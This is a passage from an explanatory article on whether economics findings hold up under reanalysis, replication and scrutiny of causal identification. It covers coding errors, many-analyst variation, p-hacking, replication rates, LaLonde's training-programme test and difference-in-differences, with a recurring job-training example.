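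Most teams could check only the steps after data cleaning, because nearly all the papers came with cleaned data but only about 30% included the raw data and the code that cleaned it. If the training study's cleaning code had mistakenly deleted everyone who was out of work, a team that started from the cleaned file would still reproduce the 10% exactly and might never notice the error.

The teams still found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some had little effect on the conclusions, but the serious ones included many duplicated observations and wrong labels for who had received the treatment.

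Coding errors would do less harm if they were as likely to weaken a finding as to strengthen it. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested whether people catch both kinds equally often. About 1,000 applicants for research positions at the World Bank saw results from real studies in which teaching programmes had worked, then received data from an invented experiment on a similar programme. In the data, 99 stood for a missing test score. Applicants who forgot to remove the 99s would find that the programme helped pupils or harmed them, depending on the version of the data, when it actually had almost no effect.

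Applicants were almost 20% more likely to notice the mistake when it made the programme look harmful, a result they did not expect. Experienced economists may be more careful than job applicants, but they too have more reason to look for a bug when a result surprises them. Honest mistakes are therefore more likely to be published when they support the expected answer.

### Other reasonable analyses

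Brodeur and his colleagues' teams also tested robustness by changing the analysis in ways they thought reasonable. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant with the same sign (71% in economics). In economics, the rate was 77% when the teams changed the control variables (the other characteristics an analysis adjusts for), 63% when they changed the sample, for example by excluding extreme values, and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. The 45% figure comes from only 96 reanalyses.

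An estimate can lose its significance without getting smaller. The training study found a gain of $2,000 with a standard error of $800. If another method gave the same $2,000 with a standard error of $1,100, the result would no longer be significant, but $2,000 would still be the best guess. This helps explain why the median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the original size even though more than a quarter of the significant results became insignificant. Only about 7% of reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction, and only three studies had no significant results left.

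The 99% is a median, and some individual effects changed a lot. About 9% of the effects shrank to half their original size or less, 16% at least doubled, and 6% changed direction. Large increases and decreases roughly cancelled out across the whole collection of papers, but that doesn't help a city that is relying on one paper.

Brodeur and colleagues warn that their sample may give an upper bound on reproducibility, because the journals are among the best and enforce their rules on sharing, and because papers that use public data are over-represented. Teams with more coding experience found lower robustness, which the researchers think is because experienced people are better at spotting problems. If they are right, robustness would have been even lower with an expert team on every paper.

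Teams may also be biased in the other direction. A team may try many alternative analyses and report mainly those in which the result disappears, which Brodeur and his colleagues call reverse specification searching. Teams might do this because overturning a published finding is more exciting than confirming it. The organisers told them that overturning findings was not the goal, and only 3.6% of teams said they had picked a paper because they doubted its main results. Still, the finding about experience is ambiguous, because experts may also be better at finding the one analysis that makes a sound result disappear. It's unclear which bias is larger.

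### Many teams, one dataset

In a many-analyst study, several researchers independently use the same data to answer the same question. Comparing their answers shows how much a result depends on who did the analysis. Readers of an ordinary paper can't see this because they get only one team's answer.

For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Balazs Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five people reanalyse the data behind each one. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, and 57% came within 0.2. The reanalysts reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of cases, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%.

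In the training study, where earnings have a standard deviation of $12,000, the narrow tolerance would be $600, so any estimate between $1,400 and $2,600 would match the original $2,000. The wide tolerance would be $2,400, so even an estimate of zero would match. For small effects like this one, the 57% is a generous measure of agreement, and the 34% is more useful to someone who needs to know the effect's size. The 100 studies came from all the social and behavioural sciences, so the rates for economics alone may be different.

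Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues ran a many-analyst study of economics in particular, *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), to find out where the disagreement comes from. They asked 146 teams to estimate how an American policy that let some undocumented immigrants work legally had affected full-time employment among those eligible. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time:

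| What the organisers fixed | Range covered by the middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|
| Very little | 3.1 percentage points |
| The research design | 4.0 points |
| The research design and the cleaned data | 2.4 points |

Telling every team to use the same research design did not bring their estimates closer together, largely because teams did not follow the instructions exactly. Giving them the same cleaned data helped more. Cleaning data involves deciding whom to include, what counts as full-time work and what to do about missing answers. In the first round, the teams' sample sizes differed by hundreds of thousands of people. Economists usually argue about research design and rarely describe data cleaning in much detail, so readers may be worrying too much about the design and too little about the cleaning.

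The standard error in a paper leaves out this kind of disagreement, which some economists call nonstandard error. Suppose that estimates of the training effect by different competent teams typically varied by $600. If this variation is unrelated to the luck of the draw, the total uncertainty is

√(800² + 600²) = $1,000,

and the 95% range for the gain widens from $430–$3,570 to about $40–$3,960. This is a rough calculation, and it may exaggerate the problem. Some of the teams in a many-analyst study make mistakes or choose a worse method than the original authors did, and their answers are not a good reason to doubt a better one.

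### Dropping a few observations

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, propose a different test of robustness, based on how few observations a researcher would have to drop to reverse a study's conclusion.

Trying every possible set of observations would take far too long. There are more than a billion ways to choose four people out of 400, so even at one second per analysis the search would take over 33 years. Broderick and her colleagues use a shortcut:

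1. Calculate roughly how much the estimate would change if the analysis gave each person slightly less weight.
2. Rank people by this influence, and drop those who do most to support the conclusion.
3. Run the original analysis again without them.

If the conclusion changes in the third step, the study does depend on those few people. If it doesn't, some other small group might still reverse it, because the first step is an approximation that adds up each person's influence separately. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines when approximations like this miss such a group.

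Broderick and colleagues give the example of an experiment in Mexico on microcredit, or small loans to poor households. Dropping one of about 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. The original estimate was not clearly different from zero, so a small change could reverse its sign. A more surprising example is an experiment in Oregon, where the state used a lottery to offer public health insurance to poor adults. Dropping less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of the effect on some health outcomes, even though the standard errors were small. Other results they checked held up after dropping 5% or even 10% of the data.

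A study can fail this test without having any errors or extreme values. If people's influence on the estimate follows a bell curve, the most that dropping 1% of them can change it is roughly

*0.0266 × standard error × √(number of people)*

In the training study of 900 people, this is 0.0266 × 800 × 30, or about $640. The nine most influential people would mostly be trained people who earned a lot and untrained people who earned very little. Without them, the estimated gain would fall from $2,000 to about $1,360 and would no longer be statistically significant.

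The larger version of the study has 90,000 people, a standard error of $80 and an estimated gain of $200, so its p-value is the same. The formula gives 0.0266 × 80 × 300, which is again about $640 but is now more than three times the estimated gain. Dropping the most influential 1% of people would make the course look harmful. The standard error shrinks as a study grows, but the most influential 1% can still shift the estimate by just as much. Whether dropping them can reverse the result depends on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary differences between people, and $200 is tiny when earnings typically vary by $12,000.

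So a study that fails the test is not necessarily wrong. The larger study may be correct that training raises earnings by $200 on average. No honest researcher would remove exactly the people who most support a finding, and randomly losing 1% of the sample would hardly matter. Some programmes may also be meant to produce large gains for a few people. If a loan scheme works by helping one borrower in 200 to build a large business, dropping those borrowers would remove a real benefit.

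Failing this test is more worrying when people are missing from the data for a reason. If the trained people who did worst moved away and didn't answer the follow-up survey, the absence of just a few of them could have created the whole $200. Failing also matters when applying the result elsewhere, because another city might have slightly fewer of the people who benefited most. Broderick and her colleagues recommend keeping such results but being more cautious about applying them to somewhat different populations.

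It also helps to check which observations the result depends on. Trimming extreme values does not necessarily make results less sensitive, as Broderick and her colleagues found with data from Mexico's Progresa programme. If the influential people in the training study are ordinary workers with reliable tax records, there is nothing to fix. New Zealand in 1951 was a much worse observation to depend on, because historical sources disagree on whether its economy shrank that year or grew by about 14%. Without it, Reinhart and Rogoff's published average would have shown growth of about 1.2% a year across the other six countries, instead of −0.1%.

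## Whether a statistically significant result recurs in new data

Reanalysing the same data can't show whether a result arose by chance in the original sample, so researchers also repeat studies with new data. In these repeat studies, roughly half of the significant results in economics and related fields have been significant again, and the effects have usually been smaller. Some of these failures and smaller effects would occur even if every researcher were honest and journals published everything.

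### Why significant results tend to be too large

The job-training study shows how large the winner's curse can be. Its standard error is $800, so only estimates of about $1,570 or more are significant. If the course raises earnings by $1,000 a year, the significant estimates will average about $2,000. The study's estimate was $2,000, so the true gain may be only half that.

In practice nobody knows the true effect, so readers have to work backwards from the estimate. It helps to measure everything in standard errors, which makes the training study's estimate 2.5 instead of $2,000. The reasoning then has four steps:

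1. An estimate, *z*, is the true effect plus luck. The luck has a standard deviation of 1, because the unit is the standard error.
2. Across many similar studies, suppose the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of *t*. If *t* is large, researchers are mostly studying effects that are big compared with their standard errors.
3. Luck is unrelated to the true effects, so the variances (the squared standard deviations) add up. The estimates have a variance of *t*² + 1, and *t*² of this comes from real differences between effects.
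4. The best guess keeps only the real share of the estimate:

*best guess of the true effect = z × t² ÷ (1 + t²)*

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. If *t* is 1, half the variation between estimates is real and half is luck, so a just-significant estimate of 1.96 shrinks to 0.98. If *t* is 2, four fifths of the variation is real, so the same estimate shrinks only to 1.57.

The same model gives the chance that a replication of the same size finds a significant effect in the same direction. The variance of the new estimate is the sum of the replication's sampling variance, which is 1, and the remaining uncertainty about the true effect, which has a variance of *t*²/(1 + *t*²). For *t* = 1 and an original estimate of 1.96, the new estimate will average 0.98, with a standard deviation of √1.5, or about 1.22. To be significant, it has to reach 1.96, which is 0.8 standard deviations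 above that average. This will happen about 21% of the time.

| Spread of true effects (*t*) | Best guess if *z* = 1.96 | Chance of replication | Best guess for the training study (*z* = 2.5) | Chance of replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 8% | $400 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 21% | $1,000 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 39% | $1,600 | 51% |
| Very large | 1.96 | 50% | $2,000 | 65% |

Even in the last row, where the estimate needs no shrinkage, a just-significant result replicates only half the time. If the true effect is exactly at the significance threshold, a new estimate is as likely to fall below it as above it.

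Two studies with the same p-value can need very different amounts of shrinkage. Suppose the true effects of courses like this one have a spread of $800. Then *t*, the spread divided by the standard error, is 1 for the study of 900 people and 10 for the imaginary study of 90,000, whose standard error is $80. The smaller study's estimate shrinks from $2,000 to $1,000, and the larger study's from $200 to $198.

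The bell curve around zero is convenient but often a poor assumption. If similar courses raise earnings by $800 on average, the city should shrink the estimate towards $800 instead of zero. With *t* = 1, the best guess is then halfway between $800 and $2,000, or $1,400. The course must add $1,200 to be worth its cost, so the city could decide to run it based on this guess but reject it based on the $1,000 it gets by shrinking towards zero.

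### How often a result with a given p-value should replicate

The formula requires an estimate of how large true effects typically are. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated this from published test results in several fields. They replaced the bell curve with a distribution fitted to each field, but their formula works in much the same way. It calculates the chance that a new study of the same size would succeed for each possible true effect, then averages those chances. True effects get more weight if they are common in the field and would often produce the p-value in question.

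Publication bias does not appear in this formula. It changes how many results with p = 0.05 readers see compared with p = 0.5, but not how likely a result with p = 0.05 is to replicate. Suppose 1,000 studies get a p-value of 0.05, and 400 of them are about large effects and 600 about small ones. If journals publish half of these studies, readers will see 200 about large effects and 300 about small ones. If journals publish a tenth, readers will see 40 and 60. The mix stays the same because editors can't use the p-value to tell the two groups apart.

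This depends on journals selecting studies only by their statistical significance. If editors also prefer surprising results, published results with p = 0.05 may be less likely to replicate than unpublished ones with the same p-value. Vu and Faridani also had to correct for publication bias when they estimated how common true effects of different sizes are, because journals over-represent large ones.

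For laboratory experiments in economics, they estimate that a result with p = 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating at the same sample size. In the simple model above, that chance corresponds to a *t* of about 1.15. With p = 0.01 the chance is 40%, so the training study, with its p-value of 0.012, would have a slightly lower chance. Moving from p = 0.10 to p = 0.05, a step researchers often treat as important, raises the chance only from 19% to 25%. A chance of 80% requires a p-value below about 0.00006, which only 3 of the 18 experiments in their sample had.

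A more flexible version of the method, applied to a larger set of economics papers, put the chance at p = 0.05 at 34% for randomised trials and between 43% and 50% for quasi-experiments, which use observational data on people whom a rule or event happened to treat differently. Most of the difference seems to come from sample size. Quasi-experiments tend to have many more participants, so their standard errors are smaller and an effect of the same size is more standard errors from zero.

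A biased method can produce the same wrong result in every new sample, so the higher figure does not mean that quasi-experiments identify causes more reliably.

Vu and Faridani checked their formula against 70 real replications in economics, psychology and other social sciences, using the sample sizes of those replications. On average, its predictions closely matched the actual replication rate. The formula's mean squared error was 0.216, slightly better than the 0.220 of prediction markets in which researchers had bet on the same studies. But giving every study a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, so the formula is much better at predicting the overall rate than at picking out which studies will replicate. Half of the 18 economics experiments had p-values of 0.01 or less, so the 25% figure for p = 0.05 relies more on the model than on replications of economics results near that threshold.

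### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication does not show that the effect is zero. Vu and Faridani call an effect "near-null" if a replication of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of finding it significant in the right direction. For the training study, that would be a gain or loss of less than about $250. They estimate that when an economics experiment reports p = 0.05, there is a 16% chance that the effect is near-null. A successful replication of the same size lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%.

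Failure changes so little because it is common either way. A replication would fail about 97% of the time if the effect were near-null, and 75% of the time overall:

*after a failure: 0.16 × 0.97 ÷ 0.75 = 0.21*  
*after a success: 0.16 × 0.03 ÷ 0.25 = 0.02*

A failure in a much larger replication is stronger evidence, because a large study would probably have detected a real effect of moderate size.

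Kevin Lang's 2025 estimate is higher. He found that about 65% of the null hypotheses that economics papers narrowly reject are likely to be true. The two estimates use different samples and, more importantly, different assumptions. Lang's model allows many effects to be exactly zero, while Vu and Faridani assume a smooth spread of effects, with many small ones. Published test results can hardly show which assumption is right. The difference may not matter much to the city, because neither a gain of $100 nor a gain of zero would justify the cost of the course.

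### Publication bias and p-hacking

Insignificant results may go unpublished because editors reject them or researchers don't bother to write them up. Researchers can also produce significant results by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. If the course had no effect, a single test would have a 5% chance of finding one. If the researchers tested five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one would be significant would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers can p-hack without being dishonest, because each new analysis may seem like an improvement on the last.

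Both practices can leave detectable patterns in published results. Without selection, the distribution of results should be smooth, so about as many should fall just above the threshold of 1.96 standard errors as just below it. If journals contain many more results at 1.98 than at 1.94, editors or researchers have probably been selecting significant ones. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports a large jump of this kind in the original results of the papers that teams reanalysed, and none in the reanalyses. This is consistent with selection having caused the jump, although almost any change to the analyses would have smoothed it out.

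Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, used this idea to compare research methods across more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals. They found that selection was worst in studies using instrumental variables, and no better in the five most prestigious journals than in the others. They found no sign that peer review was reducing selection or that it was declining over time.

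The table compares some figures from *Methods Matter* with later estimates by Vu and Faridani, who used the same tests but corrected them for rounding.

| Method | What researchers compare | Just-significant results relative to just-insignificant ones | Later estimate of how much crossing the 5% threshold raises the chance of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | People whom some outside factor, such as distance from a college, made more or less likely to get the treatment | Clearly more | 27% |
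| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 25% more | 2% |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below a cut-off, such as a pass mark | 3% more | −3% |
| Randomised trial | Winners and losers of a lottery | Fewer | 3% |

Rounding probably explains why the two columns disagree about difference-in-differences. If a paper reports an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the ratio appears to be exactly 2, which is just significant, but the unrounded ratio could be anything from about 1 to 5. When Sebastian Kranz and Peter Pütz accounted for rounding in 2022, the evidence of selection at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables.

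Uri Simonsohn made a different criticism in a blog post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Which economic methods are in practice statistically more honest than others?* (2020). He argued that a literature with more bunching just past the significance threshold isn't necessarily less trustworthy. Simonsohn distinguishes slow p-hacking, in which each new analysis changes the p-value a little, from fast p-hacking, in which it changes a lot. Adjusting the definition of an extreme value until the p-value falls from 0.06 to 0.049 is slow p-hacking, while throwing away a failed experiment and running it again is fast. Slow p-hacking causes most of the bunching, because people stop as soon as the result is significant. A repeated experiment can produce a p-value anywhere below the threshold, so it adds less to the bunching.

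Vu and Faridani's results support Simonsohn's point. They estimate that a result with p = 0.06 is almost exactly as likely to replicate as one with p = 0.049, so nudging the first below 0.05 hardly makes it less reliable than it looks. Randomised trials also show less bunching than studies using instrumental variables, but their just-significant results are less likely to replicate. Fast p-hacking is more of a problem for Vu and Faridani's formula, because a researcher who repeats a worthless experiment until the result is significant will always have something to publish. Journals will therefore contain more worthless results at each p-value than the formula assumes.

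*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that p-hacking can even bring the average published estimate closer to the truth. Suppose again that the true gain from training is $1,000. If journals publish only significant results, the published estimates will average about $2,000. A researcher who nudges an estimate from $1,400 to $1,570 to make it significant adds a published result that is only $570 too high, which lowers the average and so reduces the exaggeration. If journals published everything, the average would be right without p-hacking, and the same nudge would make it too high. In the model, fast p-hacking always makes the exaggeration worse.

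Using the model, Cai and her colleagues estimated that p-hacking had offset up to 54% of the bias from selective publication in research on nudges (small changes in how choices are presented), but had increased the bias by 27% in research on foreign aid and growth. These estimates rely on strong assumptions about the distribution of true effects, and Cai and her colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They don't think p-hacking is desirable, partly because it produces more false positives.

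### Statistical power in economics

The winner's curse is worst when statistical power is low, and power seems to be very low in much of economics. In *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (2017), John Ioannidis, Tom Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos examined about 64,000 estimates from more than 6,700 studies in 159 areas of research. Power depends on the true effect, which they approximated in each area with averages that gave the most weight to the most precise estimates. They then calculated how likely each study was to detect an effect of that size.

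The median power was 18% or less. In half of the areas, nearly 90% of the estimates came from studies with less than the conventional 80% power. Ioannidis and his colleagues concluded that nearly 80% of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and about a third by a factor of four or more. The winner's curse would produce roughly this much exaggeration, since significant estimates from a study with 18% power average about 2.4 times the true effect.

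The method assumes that each research area has a single true effect, which may not be the case. A minimum wage, for example, may reduce employment in one place and raise it in another. A study that correctly measured a large effect in one place would then count as exaggerated, because the average across places is smaller. But if publication bias also affects the most precise studies, the averages are too high and the true power is even lower than 18%.

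Later results are more mixed. *Exaggeration in top economic journals and across strategies* uses the tests that Brodeur, Cook and Heyes collected from papers published in 2015 and 2018, and finds limited exaggeration in some papers and substantial exaggeration in many others, with no large differences between methods. Vu and Faridani's formula implies that 49% of the 18 laboratory experiments in economics would replicate at their original sample sizes. This suggests power higher than 18%, though all of these experiments came from two of the most selective journals in economics, and many had p-values far below 0.05.

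### Studies repeated with new data

In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 18 experiments that had appeared in the *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* from 2011 to 2014. Eleven of the 18 (61%) replicated, and on average the new effects were 66% as large as the originals.

Camerer and his colleagues chose sample sizes that would give each replication a power of about 92% if the original estimate was exactly right, which implies about 17 successes in 18 studies. But significant estimates are usually too high. Vu and Faridani's formula, which accounts for this, predicts a success rate of 57%, or about 10 successes. Luck in the original experiments is therefore enough to explain the failures, though 18 studies are too few to rule out other causes.

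*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger project, which tried to replicate claims from 164 papers across these fields, including 24 in economics or finance. The papers were published from 2009 to 2018. The project belongs to the same research programme as Miske and colleagues' tests of reproducibility. Before each replication began, independent reviewers checked the team's plan, together with an author of the original study if one was willing, and the team registered it.

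Of the 164 papers, 80.8 (49.3%) replicated. The count is fractional because a paper with several claims counts as a partial success if only some of them replicate. Another 9.7% gave a significant result in the opposite direction. In economics, 10.2 of 24 papers (42.5%) replicated. With so few papers, the 95% range is roughly 23% to 62%, and Tyner and colleagues found no clear difference between disciplines.

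The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation for the economics papers was 0.13, compared with 0.28 in the original studies. A correlation of 0.28 means that one variable accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other, while 0.13 means less than 2%.

Across all fields, the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If the true effect were half that size, the chance would fall to about 63%. So if most original estimates were about twice the true effect, many replications would fail even though the effects were real.

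The replication rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, and the rates across all fields ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data and testing whether the combined effect was significant, which favours success because every original result was positive. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval. This test is harsh because even a replication that finds a larger effect than the original can fail it. The stricter test may still be more useful to the city, which needs to know the size of the gain.

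It is also unclear how well the 24 papers represent economics. The project began with a random sample, which included 255 eligible papers in economics and finance, but teams started replications of only 27 and finished 24. They chose the ones they had the money and expertise to repeat. A laboratory experiment is fairly cheap to run again, but researchers can't rerun a national tax reform. Studies that are hard to repeat could be more reliable, because they often have large samples, or less reliable, because researchers know nobody will check them.

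### Why another project found a rate of 87%

Brodeur and colleagues' 2026 project mostly reanalysed the original data, but some of its teams also brought in new data. Of the significant estimates they tested in this way, 87% stayed significant in the same direction. This is about twice the rate that Tyner and colleagues found for economics. The two projects differ in several ways:

| | Tyner and colleagues | *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* |
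|---|---|---|
| New data | A fresh sample, or existing data that the original study had not used | For example, later waves of a survey, or an alternative source |
| Economics papers | From a random sample, narrowed by what was feasible | Recent papers in leading journals that share data, mostly chosen by the teams |
| Analysis | Reviewed and registered in advance | Left to each team |
| What the rate counts | 24 papers | 368 estimates |
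| Significant again, same direction | 42.5% | 87% |

The new data in Brodeur and his colleagues' project could be very similar to the old. A later wave of the same survey asks the same questions in the same country and may include some of the same people. The replication is also less independent if a team adds the new wave to the old data instead of analysing it separately. Suppose researchers add 300 new people to the original 900 in the training study. Even if the course is useless and the original $2,000 estimate was due to chance, the combined result has about a 66% chance of being significant, because three quarters of the combined data come from the original study. Tyner and colleagues had 27 replications that mixed old and new data this way and left them out of their main results.

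The choice of papers probably matters too. Most of Brodeur and colleagues' teams chose a paper from a shortlist of about five. Most of the papers did not report experiments, and studies that use large surveys tend to have small standard errors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 51% of Tyner and colleagues' replications with existing data succeeded. Those replications covered older papers from all the social sciences, so the comparison is rough.

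Counting estimates instead of papers can also change the rate a lot. In an invented example, ten papers supply 370 estimates. One paper has 280, and all of them hold up. The other nine have ten each, and 42 of those 90 hold up. The rate is 87% if each estimate counts equally but only 52% if each paper does. The number of results that teams actually reanalysed also varied widely, with an average of about 60 per paper and a maximum of 421. Tyner and colleagues tested fewer than two claims per paper on average, so counting each claim separately changes their overall rate only from 49% to 55%.

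For a city official who has found one significant result in an economics journal, the 42.5% is the better starting point because it comes from independent data and counts each paper once, although its margin of error is wide. The 87% is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a result from a large survey will recur in the next wave. Both rates are averages, so the official should be more confident in a result with p = 0.0001 than in one with p = 0.04.

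## Whether the study isolated a cause

A pattern found in a large survey may recur in every later wave without being evidence that one thing caused another. Economists use "identification" for the assumptions under which a pattern measures a causal effect.

### Omitted variables

Suppose the training course is useless, but motivated people earn $4,000 a year more than others whether or not they take it. People decide for themselves whether to enrol, and 60% of the trainees are motivated, compared with 30% of everyone else. The course will then appear to raise earnings:

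*false effect = effect of motivation on earnings × difference in the share of motivated people*  
*= $4,000 × (0.60 − 0.30) = $1,200*

Economists call this omitted-variable bias, because the analysis leaves out motivation. The false effect of $1,200 equals the gain that would make the course worth its cost to the city. In a study of 90,000 people with a standard error of $80, that effect would be 15 standard errors from zero, so nearly every replication would succeed.

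The bias can also hide a real effect. If the course recruits people who are struggling, perhaps only 30% of trainees and 60% of others are motivated. The bias is then −$1,200, and a course that adds $1,000 to earnings will appear to lower them by $200.

If researchers could measure motivation, they could compare motivated trainees with motivated people who didn't enrol, and the bias would disappear. Usually they have only rough substitutes, such as schooling and past earnings. Suppose that among people with the same schooling and past earnings, the gap in motivation is 15 percentage points instead of 30. Adjusting for both would then remove half the bias, but the researchers couldn't tell that the other half remained.

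### LaLonde's test

Robert LaLonde found a way to measure this kind of bias. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986) used an American experiment from the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration, which offered temporary jobs and support to people with very poor prospects, including former addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. A lottery decided who got a place. Among the men LaLonde studied, those who won a place earned on average $886 more in 1978 than those who did not.

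He then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, the PSID and the CPS, as an economist without a lottery might have done, and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. The table shows some of his estimates of the programme's effect on men's annual earnings, in 1982 dollars.

| Method | Experiment's control group | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
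| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Difference in earnings growth, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings and all other recorded characteristics | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The simple comparison with the PSID was wrong by more than $16,000. Almost all of that error arose because the men in the PSID were already earning about $16,000 more than the trainees in 1975, before the programme. Adjusting for age, schooling and race removed only about half of the error.

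The experimental estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $476 and a 95% range from about −$70 to $1,840. Some of the survey estimates fall within that range, but without the experiment, nobody would have known which ones to believe. The difference in earnings growth came fairly close to the experimental estimate, but LaLonde thought economists would probably have rejected it. The trainees were younger than the men in the surveys, and their earnings had fallen just before they joined, so their earnings would probably have grown faster than the other men's even without the programme.

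Checking that two groups had similar earnings before the programme is sensible, but it can also fail to reveal a bad comparison. LaLonde also studied women on welfare, for whom the experiment found a gain of $851. One of his comparison groups was 118 women from the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and were out of work in early 1976. Their 1975 earnings were almost the same as the trainees', and the estimate hardly changed from one method to another, but it was still about $2,100 too high.

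### Modern methods on the same data

Economists have since developed better ways to adjust for differences between groups. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed a subset of LaLonde's men for whom they also had earnings from 1974. They kept only the survey members who resembled the trainees. The experiment had found a gain of $1,794 for this subset of men, and their estimates came close to that figure.

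*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) tested a range of modern methods on these data. All of them assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got the programme is as good as random. They also require overlap, which means that for every trainee, the survey contains somebody similar.

With the CPS as the comparison group, every method gave a positive estimate, and several came close to the experimental figure of $1,794. When Imbens and Xu dropped people who had no good match in the other group, the estimates moved closer together and centred on the experimental figure for the remaining trainees, $1,911.

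The PSID gave worse results, with estimates ranging from $4 to $2,420 when everyone in it was included. After Imbens and Xu dropped the poor matches, the methods again agreed more closely, but their estimates were all negative, while the experiment showed a gain of $306 for the same trainees. These samples were small, so the differences could be due to chance. Still, agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they may all depend on the same false assumption.

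Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. They estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before it began. With the experimental control group, the estimate was close to zero. With a comparison group from either survey, every method gave a large negative estimate, so the trainees differed from similar-looking survey members in some way the methods hadn't adjusted for. The main estimates may be somewhat less biased than this test suggests, because they also adjust for 1975 earnings. Still, the test suggests that the success with the CPS was partly luck.

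The average estimate from the full CPS was right only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. In the experimental data, estimates for different kinds of trainee ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. With the full CPS, they ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative.

Adjustment can work better than this. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a study of Massachusetts lottery players that measured how the size of a prize affected later earnings. The data included the players' earnings in each of the six years before they won, and passed the placebo tests easily. This makes sense because luck decides most of the difference between a large prize and a small one. Adjustment is harder for job training because people enrol, or are chosen, for reasons closely connected to their earnings.

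### Difference-in-differences

Economists often look for situations in which they don't have to measure everything that affects the outcome. One way is to compare changes over time. Suppose average earnings rise from $20,000 to $23,000 in a town that opens a training centre, and from $21,000 to $23,000 in a town that doesn't. The estimated effect of the centre is $3,000 − $2,000 = $1,000. Permanent differences between the towns cancel out.

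The method, called difference-in-differences, relies on parallel trends, meaning that without the centre, earnings in both towns would have risen by the same amount. This would be false if the first town had opened its centre because a large employer was about to arrive. Researchers usually check whether earnings in the two towns moved in parallel in earlier years. A gap that was already widening is evidence against the assumption, but parallel trends in the past don't guarantee parallel trends afterwards, and with noisy data the check can easily miss a difference. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 49 political science studies and found that few clearly violated the assumption, but many had little evidence to support it.

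Another problem arises when places start a programme at different times. Suppose that two towns would always have average earnings of $20,000 without the course, and that the course adds $1,000 in its first year and $3,000 in its second. One town starts in year 2 and the other in year 3:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early town | $20,000 | $21,000 | $23,000 |
| Late town | $20,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |

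Between years 1 and 2, earnings rise by $1,000 in the early town and stay flat in the late one, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of $1,000. Between years 2 and 3, the late town starts the course and gains $1,000, while the early town gains another $2,000. If researchers treat the early town as the control group, the course appears to reduce earnings by $1,000. Economists call this a "forbidden comparison" because the control group is still responding to the course.

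The regression economists have traditionally used averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of zero. The true average effect over the three town-years with the course is about $1,667. If the second-year effect had been $4,000, the regression would have shown a loss of $500, even though the course never hurt anyone. Newer methods avoid this by comparing towns only with others that haven't started yet.

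*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon 2018) and several other papers from around that time made economists worry that many published results were wrong for this reason. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) checked this by using AI agents to search ten leading economics journals and rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 papers with the old method and two newer ones.

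The old and new estimates had a correlation of about 0.9. The sign changed in about 15% of comparisons with one of the newer methods and 12% with the other, but the estimates were often too noisy for this to mean much. The sign changed and the estimates differed significantly in only about 4% and 3% of comparisons. In the typical analysis, effects that the old method counted backwards, like the early town's, made up only 1.4% of the total weight. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 40% and 9% larger on average.

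The problem seems to be worse in business research. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) followed Hull's procedure and found that signs changed in 25% and 18% of comparisons. These figures come from fewer than 30 papers, so one unusual paper can shift them a lot. Disagreement was more common in studies where every unit was eventually treated, which leaves no clean control group at the end.

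Hull's results are reassuring about forbidden comparisons, but not about parallel trends. The old and new methods both rely on parallel trends, so if that assumption is false, they may produce nearly the same wrong estimate.

### Instrumental variables

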